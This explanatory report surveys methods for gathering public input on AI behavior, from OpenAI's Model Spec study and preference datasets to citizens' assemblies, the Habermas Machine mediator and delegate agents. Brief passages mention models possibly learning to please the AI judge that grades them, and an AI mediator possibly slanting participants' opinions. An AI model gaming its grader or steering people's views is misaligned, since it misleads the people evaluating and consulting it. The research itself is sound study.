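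To compare the participants' rankings with the Spec, the researchers had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Spec. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

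The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of replies, two random rankings would agree on about half of them. The model also learned from human preferences during training, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it might agree with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec. Having the same model rank the replies without the Spec would show how much of the agreement comes from the document.

The researchers then looked for changes that would reduce the disagreements. In one approach, a researcher read the participants' judgments and proposed changes, and a model checked these against the participants' written reasons. In the other, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. The researcher noticed subtler points, for example that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated approach could handle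 far more data. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they supported the final proposals from either approach.

OpenAI distinguished proposals that clarified what the Model Spec already intended from those that changed its principles. After internal review, it adopted some proposals, deferred others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. It warned that it was less likely to change rules with higher authority in the Spec.

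OpenAI's reasons for caution mainly concern political content and erotica. Participants ranked replies to specific requests, so their rankings couldn't show whether a looser rule would allow mass political manipulation. They could also approve of erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional dependence. These limits are real, but the study's other weaknesses, such as its small English-reading sample, apply equally to the changes OpenAI accepted.

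OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes public feedback as one of several things that prompt revisions to the Spec, along with problems found internally, changes in safety policy, and new products. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. The public has no vote, though OpenAI reports that it has made many changes since 2024 because of public feedback.

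### Criteria in participants' own words

A ranking shows which reply someone prefers but not why. In the same study, OpenAI also asked people to rate six suggested criteria for a good reply, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and let them add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the results for 986 requests in *CoVal*. The full version keeps about 15 criteria per request, many of which conflict. For the core version, a model merged similar criteria and selected up to four that were highly rated and compatible, with some human review.

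Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants. In one of their examples, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One core criterion is that the reply should affirm same-sex relationships as morally and socially equal to heterosexual ones, and another is that it should stay neutral and avoid personal opinions. The parent may well not share the belief in the first criterion, and a reply would have trouble meeting both.

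The scoring also favors the suggested criteria over those that participants wrote. In the full version, a criterion counts in proportion to

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼.

A suggested criterion with 16 ratings counts twice as much as an added criterion with the same average rating, because only the person who wrote the added criterion saw it.

To check whether the criteria predict what people like, the researchers had 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, rank fresh replies to 140 of the requests. An individual preferred the higher-scoring of two replies a little over 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The scores put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the group's average ranking. The full and core versions did almost equally well, which suggests that the short version loses little, though a test against the average ranking is a poor way to find out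 what a minority has lost.

### Ratings from many countries

Researchers have also collected ratings that any developer can use for training. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the replies. Many conversations were about subjects that people in the participant's community disagree on. The dataset links each score to a profile of the person who gave it, so a developer can see whose preferences it is using.

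The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these differences may be noise, since even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups choose one model for everybody. Small groups tended to choose worse models for the population than large ones, and all-male groups did worse than representative ones. Compared with representative groups, groups of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the US sample slightly better on average but suited non-white people less well. The most popular model in the US sample would be a person's favorite only 45% of the time when shown with three others chosen at random.

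The participants all spoke English, and they were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) addresses this skew by reweighting PRISM's raters to resemble American adults before training on their ratings. It tests the trained models against the Public constitution from Anthropic's exercise, so different people supplied the standard and the training data.

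Reweighting can't help if the replies people choose from are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. For each everyday request, people chose among an ordinary reply from a Llama model, a balanced reply, and replies that the researchers had selected to express opposing values. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same requests. The models' English answers leaned almost entirely toward secular and self-expression values, and covered the preferences of only 41% of the people surveyed.

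That figure probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. Each person's score on each pair of opposing values came from about seven choices, so even people with identical preferences would have received different scores by chance.

The consequence for training is the same whatever the exact figure. When a model wrote four replies to a request in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a reply expressing traditional values. If all four replies to the son defend his mother's right to decide, a rater who thinks the family should decide can only choose between them on other grounds, such as politeness. Zhang and colleagues found that four common training and prompting methods couldn't teach a model traditional values from such data, even with PRISM's replies from 21 models.

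To fix this, they asked one model for "four responses that represent diverse values" in a single request, which raised the share of sets with a traditional reply to 60%. Models trained on these replies expressed the chosen values better than the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons, up from about half. An AI judge both labeled the training data and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly. As a similar precaution, OpenAI's study generated replies from several points of view.

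Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how people disagree on the same question instead of mistaking this for an error.

### Asking about values and goals

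Klingefjord and colleagues thought that votes on general statements and ratings of answers both missed what people care about. They had a chatbot interview 500 Americans, chosen to be representative, about three divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot helped each person write a "values card" listing what they would pay attention to in choosing how to reply. One card might include whether the reply helps the girl make her own decision, and another whether it helps her find someone with more life experience to talk to.

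Participants then saw pairs of cards and judged which value was wiser for that situation. Each judgment becomes an arrow from one card to another, and these arrows form a "moral graph". A model would follow the cards that people considered wisest in a given situation. The values of women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had designated them as experts. For the mother's treatment, the method might similarly favor people who had been through such a decision.

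About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't rank first. That is encouraging because people who accept a result they didn't vote for are treating the procedure as legitimate. But Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph, so participants approved of it without being able to judge how it would affect a model's behavior. The method also relies on a chatbot to help people identify and express their values, and the chatbot may have biases.

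A related approach separates goals from the means of achieving them. In *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), about 600 Americans helped write and voted on goals for how chatbots should handle mental health, and seven experts wrote rules to achieve them. At least 96% of the public supported the final goals, compared with 76% for a policy from an earlier version of the process. When a model graded 65 replies by the experts' rules, its scores correlated with the experts' own judgments at 0.84.

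As Konya and colleagues point out, people agree more easily on goals than on rules, partly because they can share a goal while disagreeing about how to achieve it. Their procedure also discarded any goal with 75% support or less, which helps explain the high figure. Leaving the rules to experts seems sensible for mental health. It would work less well for the son's letter, because people who all want the mother treated with dignity still disagree about whether that means letting her decide, and an expert has no special authority to settle that.

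### Global samples and people who are offline

The Collective Intelligence Project now repeats its questions regularly with people around the world. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds, in which more than 6,000 people in 70 countries answered questions about AI through an online tool that also records their reasons. In the eighth round, reported in *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the project asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how societies should share the wealth AI creates.

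Unlike a single survey, repeated rounds can show whether opinions change. But 1,041 people in 64 countries is an average of 16 per country, far too few to describe any one of them. Because the sample is drawn online, it also can't represent the 2 billion people who don't use the internet, even if it matches the world population on age or region. The organizers nonetheless call it representative of the globe.

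In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to try out democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. In its early 2024 review, the company reported that teams had trouble reaching people across digital and cultural divides. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and so more inclined to approve of how models behave. This bias would make a developer's existing rules look more popular than they are, and weighting by age or education may not remove it.

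It is also unclear who has to act on the Global Dialogues. Agnew, the project's research director, reports that nearly one in five people consider a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable, but a developer could cite this figure for or against allowing such relationships. OpenAI hosted an event for the project's Global Dialogues Challenge, where one of its researchers moderated and another was a judge. This suggests interest but does not commit the company to anything. The project has also built Weval, which the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes as letting anyone contribute to tests of AI models. Public tests could put some pressure on developers without needing their permission.

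### Who has the final say

Critics object that developers keep the final say and adopt what they already favored. The scale in *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) helps assess the first objection by measuring, from level 0 to level 5, how much power an organization has handed to a democratic process.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the organization decides alone | Ordinary company rules |
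| 1 | Informs the organization's decision | Collective Constitutional AI; Meta's Community Forums |
| 2 | Writes rules that take effect unless the organization amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance | None described here |
| 3 | Makes binding decisions | None described here |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when set conditions arise | Meta's Oversight Board, on individual posts |
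| 5 | Also controls when and how such processes take place | None described here |

Ovadya and colleagues note that the Oversight Board was not designed to represent the public, so a high level does not by itself make a process democratic. OpenAI's study was also at level 1 by their definitions, because the company chose the questions and was free to interpret or reject the answers. PRISM, Community Alignment and the moral graph did not move any developer above level 0, although a developer that used them to make a decision would reach level 1. The critics are therefore right that developers still have the final say.

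The evidence on whether developers adopt only what they already favored is less clear. Anthropic trained a research model on all of the public's ideas, about half of which were not in its own constitution. But according to Ovadya and colleagues, only one clause was used to train a model that Anthropic released. Anthropic has described that clause as a principle about respect for disability rights, which a company is unlikely to have resisted. OpenAI adopted some changes, but its clarifications by definition agreed with what it already intended, and it conceded the least on its highest-ranking rules. Neither company's account includes a clear case in which public input led it to accept a rule it had opposed.

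This pattern would also appear if the developers were acting in good faith. People already agreed with most of OpenAI's rules, and where they didn't, the company had plausible safety reasons for holding back. Ovadya and colleagues themselves warn against making a decision binding when participants are uninformed or unrepresentative. To tell good faith from convenience, outsiders would need to know what the company was willing to accept before it saw the results.

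A company can fairly easily state in advance how it will use the public's input. Ovadya and colleagues say that Anthropic's exercise could have been an example of level 2 if the company had fixed in advance how it would merge, reword, and accept or reject the public's statements. OpenAI could similarly have announced beforehand that it would reject any change that made mass political persuasion easier. Participants would then have known which questions were open, and OpenAI would have had to explain a rejection on other grounds.

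OpenAI notes that participants judged specific requests in isolation, without necessarily considering the wider consequences. This is a fair reason for the company not to bind itself to their rankings. It is also a reason to give people more information and more time, because OpenAI wrote the task and left the consequences out of it.

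## Deliberation among people, with and without AI mediators

A woman of seventy tells a pollster that her son should decide about her treatment, though she has never given it much thought. She then spends a few weekends discussing the question with forty other people. A doctor explains what a ventilator does, and a man describes making that decision for his father and regretting it. By the end she wants to decide for herself. A survey would have recorded her first answer, and so would a model that predicted surveys perfectly. The discussion also brings out her reasons, which matter to anyone writing rules for a chatbot because a percentage alone gives little idea of how to handle a slightly different case.

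Opinions can change substantially in such discussions. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues gathered about 500 American voters for a weekend event called America in One Room. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to come legally fell from 79% to 40%. Models might in principle predict such shifts, but *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), which used data from the event, found systematic biases in simulated opinions and warned that these biases could mislead policymakers.

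People may change their minds because they have become better informed, but they also give way to confident speakers. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) cites research in which randomly selected groups deliberated well, overcame polarization and were hard for elites to manipulate. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) cites more mixed evidence, including findings that assemblies can make opinions more alike or more polarized, and decisions better or worse.

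### From an invitation to a seat

A citizens' assembly usually has 30 to 200 members. Organizers invite a random sample of the population, then hold a second lottery among those who accept, usually with quotas so that members match the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Members hear from experts, discuss the issue in small groups and vote on recommendations.

Deliberative polls, which Fishkin devised, measure opinions instead of producing recommendations. Organizers survey a representative sample, give people balanced briefing materials, hold moderated discussions and then repeat the survey. A control group that takes both surveys without the discussions can show how much opinions would have changed anyway.

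Most people invited to a citizens' assembly decline. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, organizers wrote to 30,000 households, fewer than 2,000 people volunteered, and organizers selected 110 of them. Selecting volunteers by quota has the same weakness as the weighting in Pew's surveys, because it corrects only for traits that organizers measure. Suppose 30% of the public has cared for a dying parent, and 4% of them accept an invitation to discuss life support, compared with 2% of everyone else. Carers would then make up 46% of the volunteers, and a quota for education would barely change that share.

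An assembly's small size adds a good deal of random error. In a perfectly random assembly of 40, a view held by half the public could easily be held by 35% to 65% of the members. The members' votes are therefore a poor estimate of public opinion, even of informed public opinion, and their recommendations and reasons are more useful.

Assemblies are also expensive. Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000, or nearly £5,000 per member. Some public consultations take far longer than a few weekends. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how patients, doctors and advocates took 20 years to rework the formula that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Many of them praised the new formula, which weighs ten factors.

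### Public deliberation about AI

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the discussions, most participants accepted that chatbots could use past conversations to improve their answers, and that they could behave like humans, as long as users knew about it. That condition is useful to developers because it suggests a rule that a simple yes or no would have missed. But Meta commissioned the poll and was free to ignore the results, and the questions covered how chatbots should behave rather than, say, whether Meta should put them in its apps.

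Snohomish County in Washington State put a broader question to an assembly of residents, asking how the county government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and spent more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each. They considered bias, transparency, accuracy and the environmental effects of data centers, along with ways AI could improve county services. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus, so they were selective. The assembly's influence depends on how many of these recommendations the county carries out.

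Taiwan offers an example with a closer link to legislation. In 2024, when Audrey Tang was minister of digital affairs, the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to invite people to discuss online scams, many of which used AI-generated likenesses of celebrities. About 450 people then deliberated online in small groups. That summer Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law with new duties for platforms that carry advertising. But the government already wanted to act against scams, so it is hard to know how much difference the assembly made. Frazier (2026), introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, points out that polls only broadly indicate what the public thinks of different proposals for regulating AI.

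In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Tang and the political theorist Hélène Landemore propose a global citizens' assembly that is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They argue that these companies and governments are in a stag hunt: everyone would do best if all of them slowed down, but each will race ahead if it doubts that the others will hold back. To slow down, they need assurance about one another, which requires a way to verify what each company is doing and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, would not convince a rival government.

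A lottery suits this role because neither the US nor the Chinese government would choose the members. But either government could refuse to let its citizens take part, and members from countries that punish dissent may not feel free to speak. In an assembly of 200 with seats in proportion to population, India and China would have about 35 each, while the Netherlands would have less than a 50% chance of having one. Such an assembly could hardly reflect every society's opinions, so its authority would have to come from the fairness of the lottery and the quality of the reasons it gives. Landemore argues more broadly that elected officials, technical experts and companies should not decide on their own what AI is for, a view she discussed on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026).

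A separate campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, calls for community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. In July 2026 the campaign published a white paper, took part in events in Geneva and issued recommendations for the next round of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. So far the citizens' track is a proposal for how governments should conduct their talks, and governments have not agreed to be bound by anything citizens decide.

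### A mediator made of two models

Fishkin describes a "trilemma" between including everyone, treating them equally and having them think carefully. An election achieves the first two, and an assembly achieves the last two. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind hoped that AI could ease this conflict by doing some of a human mediator's work. They built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher, and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

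Participants worked in small groups, usually of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to one another. Each wrote a paragraph giving an opinion and reasons, and the system then produced a group statement in three steps:

1. A language model drafted many candidate statements from the paragraphs, for example 32.
2. A second model, the personalized reward model, predicted from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the candidates.
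3. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combined the predicted rankings and selected the best candidates.

The Schulze method compares the candidates in pairs. If one beats each of the others, it wins. If the majorities form a cycle, as they did for Ana, Ben and Chloe, the method compares chains of majorities, measuring each chain's strength by its narrowest majority. Near-copies of a statement can't split its vote or otherwise change which position wins, whereas in the earlier Borda example, adding nine rewordings of an answer made it the winner.

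The participants then ranked the selected statements, and the same voting rule picked a winner from their real rankings. Everyone wrote a critique of the winner, the system drafted revised statements, and the group voted again. One question took about 15 minutes. The predictions only decided which statements people voted on, so a bad prediction could keep a good statement off the list but could not make the group choose a bad statement over a better one on the list.

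Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They trained one randomly chosen member of each group as the mediator and offered that person a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The system's statements were longer, at about 126 words compared with 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators were not professionals, and this comparison left out the critique stage, so it does not show that the system would beat an experienced mediator who had time to revise.

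Critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. To check that people weren't just favoring whichever version came last, the researchers showed new groups two sets of later statements, one drafted with their critiques and one without. The groups ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

### How much agreement changed

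Agreement is measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60. Average agreement rose by about eight points in the main experiments. Since one person switching sides in a group of five usually changes the score by 40, eight points equals about one net switch for every five discussions. In the first of these experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

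This change is modest but real. Reading other people's opinions did not produce it, since agreement stayed the same in 75 other groups where participants rated each other's paragraphs instead of group statements. Participants in neither condition talked to one another, so the experiment does not compare the system with ordinary conversation. Opinions seemed to converge in much the same way when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than who or what writes the statement.

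The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. It met for three one-hour sessions in 2023 and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that real assemblies usually hear. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of the questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
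|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three shifts was weaker, and opinions on Brexit did not change. Four of the five shifts were toward positions usually associated with the left, and many language models also lean left. The shifts may therefore reflect the system's influence rather than people persuading one another.

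### Testing the mediator for a slant

Tessler and colleagues tested whether slanted group statements shifted people's opinions. They used another language model to turn each opinion and group statement into a list of numbers, then placed these on a line from "disagree" to "agree". For each group and question, they calculated the share of statements on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. If slanted statements did shift opinions, groups that saw a higher share of these statements should have moved further toward agreement.

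They found no significant relationship. The estimated effect was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07, so the data fit an effect of 0.22 about as well as no effect. The measure is rather coarse. Placements on the line correlated at 0.64 with the participants' own ratings, and they show only how far a text agrees or disagrees. A statement about life support could sit exactly at the group's median and still leave out every religious reason members had given. The result is some evidence against a large slant, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

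By the same measure, the system's statements gave minority opinions at least proportional weight on average. The minority made up an average of 29% of a group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. That weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, apparently because people in the minority had used their critiques to object. Participants' own opinions still moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. When outside raters compared the system's statements with the human mediators', they saw no difference in whether minority views were included.

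Skewed training data could also distort the predicted rankings. If the reward model wrongly predicts the preferences of people who write in a dialect or struggle to express themselves, statements they would like may never reach the ballot. The training data came from 2,110 British volunteers recruited online, and people over 65 were underrepresented. The system performed about as well with the demographically representative sample, but Tessler and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that researchers still need to test it on specific subgroups. They suggest showing participants the system's predictions and letting them correct mistakes.

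Feedback from people doing the task seems to matter more than a model's size. The reward model was built on Chinchilla, a fairly small and old language model, yet it predicted preferences better than the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro did with only a prompt. This suggests that developers can make up for some of what a model lacks after pretraining, if the people who give the feedback are varied enough.

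General-purpose models that summarize opinions without such training represent minorities less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 of them on written opinions from Americans. For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. Between random groups of similar sizes, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

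A trained program did the scoring, and its ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48. Some of the gap may also come from how people write, because those who felt they were in a minority often wrote hesitantly. That explanation would not help people who are unsure how to put their objections.

### When agreement is the wrong target

Some critics think the Habermas Machine has the wrong goal, even if it is unbiased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never said that discussion should be organized around reaching consensus. Other critics argue that such systems take the politics out of political disputes by treating them as technical problems.

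Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record agreement on one point and disagreement on another, which may be a good starting point for a vote. In the mother's case, a group might agree that doctors should always ask her first and disagree about what to do if she defers to her son. But a system trained to maximize endorsement may learn to produce bland statements, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen in larger groups.

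AI can also facilitate live discussions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups with an AI facilitator sent roughly 60% more messages that built consensus than groups without one, and they were more likely to vote unanimously. For one type of facilitator, the odds of a unanimous vote were about four times as high. If half of the unaided groups voted unanimously, about 80% of the groups with that facilitator would.

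People don't necessarily feel better represented as a result. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to allocate money to charities. Participants' average rating of how much they felt heard was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either of two kinds of AI facilitator, and they were equally satisfied in all three cases. Tessler and colleagues cite research in which participants on Stanford's platform for deliberative polls rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one. An automated moderator therefore seems good enough to use in place of a human to save money, but the extra agreement it produces is not evidence of a better decision.

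People who deliberate through the Habermas Machine also lose much of what they value in meeting face to face. They write to it privately, so they can be frank without worrying what others will think, but they have no chance to build trust or see how a decision affects someone else. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support human relationships. The woman in the opening example changed her mind partly because of a man's regret, which a 120-word group statement could easily leave out.

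### Several statements in place of one

When people disagree deeply, a better summary might be a short list of conflicting statements, each representing a share of the group. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for writing such a list with a mathematical guarantee of proportional representation. The method can write new statements, whereas organizers on Polis, the voting platform described earlier, can only select from those that participants submitted.

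The procedure queries a language model for two things, how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement and which statement would do best with a given set of people. To build a list of k statements for n people, it looks for a statement and a group of n/k people such that the lowest rating anyone in the group would give the statement is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the list, sets those people aside as represented, and repeats the search among the rest.

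With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The guarantee, called balanced justified representation, is that no group of 20 or more people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their assigned statements below that level.

To prove this, suppose such a group existed, and consider the first round in which the procedure set aside one of its members. The whole group was still available then, so the procedure could have chosen the statement they all wanted. The one it chose did at least as well, so everyone set aside in that round, including that member, rated the chosen statement at or above the level in question. But the group has a complaint only if no member did, so no such group can exist.

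This rules out ignoring a large minority, but a group of 19 has no protection, and a large enough group's complaint fails if even one member is satisfied. Korean Americans make up about 0.6% of the US population, so even if they all agreed, a nationally representative list would need around 170 statements to guarantee them one. A developer could instead run the process within a community, which would show whether elderly Korean Americans disagree among themselves.

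Balance also prevents a small group from seeming larger than it is. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) imagine nine people with one opinion and one person with the opposite opinion. A list that gave both opinions equal space would mislead readers. Their version of the guarantee limits the list's total length and gives nine-tenths of that length to the larger group.

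### What the guarantee assumes

The original proof assumes that the model answers both queries perfectly. To see how close GPT-4o came, Fish and colleagues had it predict how 100 Americans would rate statements about abortion on a seven-point scale, given each person's written views and ratings of four other statements. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

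Checking whether it finds the best possible statement is much harder, because nobody can list every possible statement. Fish and colleagues instead compared its statements with those that participants had written. They scored each statement by its lowest predicted rating within a random group of four, and a generated statement beat all four members' own statements 61% of the time. Because the ratings were predicted, any error in how the model represents people would affect both the statements and the test.

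Boehmer and colleagues extended the proof to imperfect answers. The guarantee then weakens gradually, so a group may have to be larger or more dissatisfied before its complaint counts. However, their result depends on the largest error the model makes for anyone, and an average of 0.93 is a poor guide to that error. If a model is accurate for most people but often wrong about older immigrants, its average error may be low while the guarantee gives those immigrants almost no protection. Skewed training would therefore do the most damage to the people the guarantee is meant to protect. Fish and colleagues say that researchers must still study and counteract bias against particular groups and viewpoints before anyone uses the method for high-stakes decisions.

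In the pilot, the 100 Americans, chosen to reflect the population on gender and past vote, wrote about abortion policy, and the procedure produced five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it legal in cases of special hardship. A second sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 of them to each statement to maximize the average rating. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o read all the opinions and write five statements directly.

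| Result among the 100 new participants | Fish and colleagues' procedure | GPT-4o asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented | 84 | 78 |
| Felt less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group found with a shared complaint (20 would break the guarantee) | 5 | 9 |

The first figure is impressive, but simply asking GPT-4o did nearly as well, so the procedure accounts for little of it. Abortion is also a favorable test because Americans have written about it at length and many of their opinions fall into familiar camps. The last row covers only complaints based on the other list's statements, so there could be larger groups that would have preferred a statement nobody wrote.

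Fish and colleagues sensibly suggest letting participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the generated list, as a safeguard. Organizers would adopt the list only if no participant's statement gave a large enough group grounds for complaint. Real votes would catch some of the model's mistakes, but a group whose members all struggle to put their view into words could still be poorly represented.

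However, the participants did not discuss abortion with each other, so the method summarizes what people already think. It would be more informative after an assembly than in place of one.

### The limits of scale

Supporters of AI mediation mainly want to use it to include more people in deliberation. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that language models can summarize and group thousands of contributions that would otherwise need teams of trained staff. However, in the tests of 18 summarizers, summaries improved only until the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, which suggests a practical limit.

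An AI mediator could work with a large group in stages. Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. People could check the statement from their own table, which they could not realistically do with a summary of 1,000 opinions. But if 10% of residents held a certain view and were spread randomly among the tables, about a third of the tables would have nobody who held it, and almost none would have a majority who did. If each stage dropped some of what the minority said, the losses would add up. Organizers could reduce them by passing disagreements up along with the common ground.

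A participant who works out how the predictions respond to strong language could also exaggerate their views to pull the statement toward their side. Participants in an experiment have little reason to do this, but lobbyists would have reason to if the result affected a law.

A faster mediator also saves participants very little time. As *Habermolt* (2026) points out, they must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. If 1,000 people each spent 25 hours on it, as Snohomish County's residents did, the total would be 25,000 hours. Some researchers therefore propose that AI agents should also participate on people's behalf.

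## AI agents that deliberate for individuals

Suppose a group of hospitals is rewriting its rules on life support and invites patients to discuss them over several weekends. A seventy-year-old woman wants a say but can't spare the time. She could spend ten minutes telling an AI agent what she wants and why. The agent would then argue for her in a discussion with other people's agents, and she could read afterward what it had said in her name.

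A digital twin also speaks as a particular person, but that person doesn't instruct it and usually never sees what it says. An AI mediator needs the person to be present. A person with her own agent instructs it, knows that it is speaking for her, and can in principle correct it. Being able to correct it is valuable because even the best twins get many of a person's answers wrong. Her instructions also give the agent a kind of authorization that a simulation lacks.

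Anthis and colleagues call such representatives "pluralistic agents". They suggest that these agents could also join discussions that would otherwise require technical training, or that rely on information that companies and governments can't readily share with the public. But a person who isn't allowed to see confidential information can't check whether her agent used it well.

### From an interview to a budget

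In this system, each agent asks the person it represents how to divide a budget among four priorities. For the topic of AI and privacy, these include consent and data ownership. The agent asks two follow-up questions, then joins four other agents in a text discussion. After each round, a separate model called the Policy Writer drafts or revises a shared budget. The agents' instructions forbid them to invent views for the people they represent or to accept proposals on their behalf. An agent may change the position it argues for if someone disproves the person's reason for holding it.

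Anthis and colleagues first tried a looser task, in which agents representing simulated people wrote rules for groups of AI agents that work together. This task proved too easy, and all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest point allowed because the agents already agreed. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but also in the policy of a group they had no part in 69% of the time. A fixed budget creates more conflict because more money for one priority means less for another.

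The experiment measured an agent's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one the person wanted. The match is 100 minus the total variation distance in percentage points, so it is 80 if a fifth of the money would have to move to make the budgets identical. In 6,000 discussions among agents built on Google's Gemini models, the average match was 75.0 with a person's own group and 68.8 with other groups on the same topic. Taking part through an agent therefore raised the match by about 6 points. The effect is real, but a plain average of the group's five preferred budgets would also give each person some influence, without any discussion. All the people in this experiment were simulated too.

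### When instructions become influence

The simulated people also gave their agents randomly assigned instructions about how to argue. The table shows how much these instructions and two other features of the discussion improved the match in the Gemini experiment. The first two figures are the average effect extended over the full range that Anthis and colleagues tested.

| Difference between agents | Gain in match (points) |
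|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| States the person's preferred percentages | 2.5 |
| Asks for more than the person wants | 2.1 |
| Speaks last in each round instead of first | 1.8 |
| Strongest Gemini model instead of weakest | 1.3 |
| Logical argument instead of emotional appeal | no significant effect |

Sending long messages instead of very short ones was worth more than half as much as having an agent in the discussion at all. The main experiment, 5,947 discussions among agents built on models from five companies, found the same pattern. Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. Exaggerating a person's wishes worked less well there than stating them accurately, which is reassuring. It is less reassuring that length mattered and logic didn't, given that deliberation is supposed to reward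 the better argument. (A logical style is not the same as a good argument, of course.)

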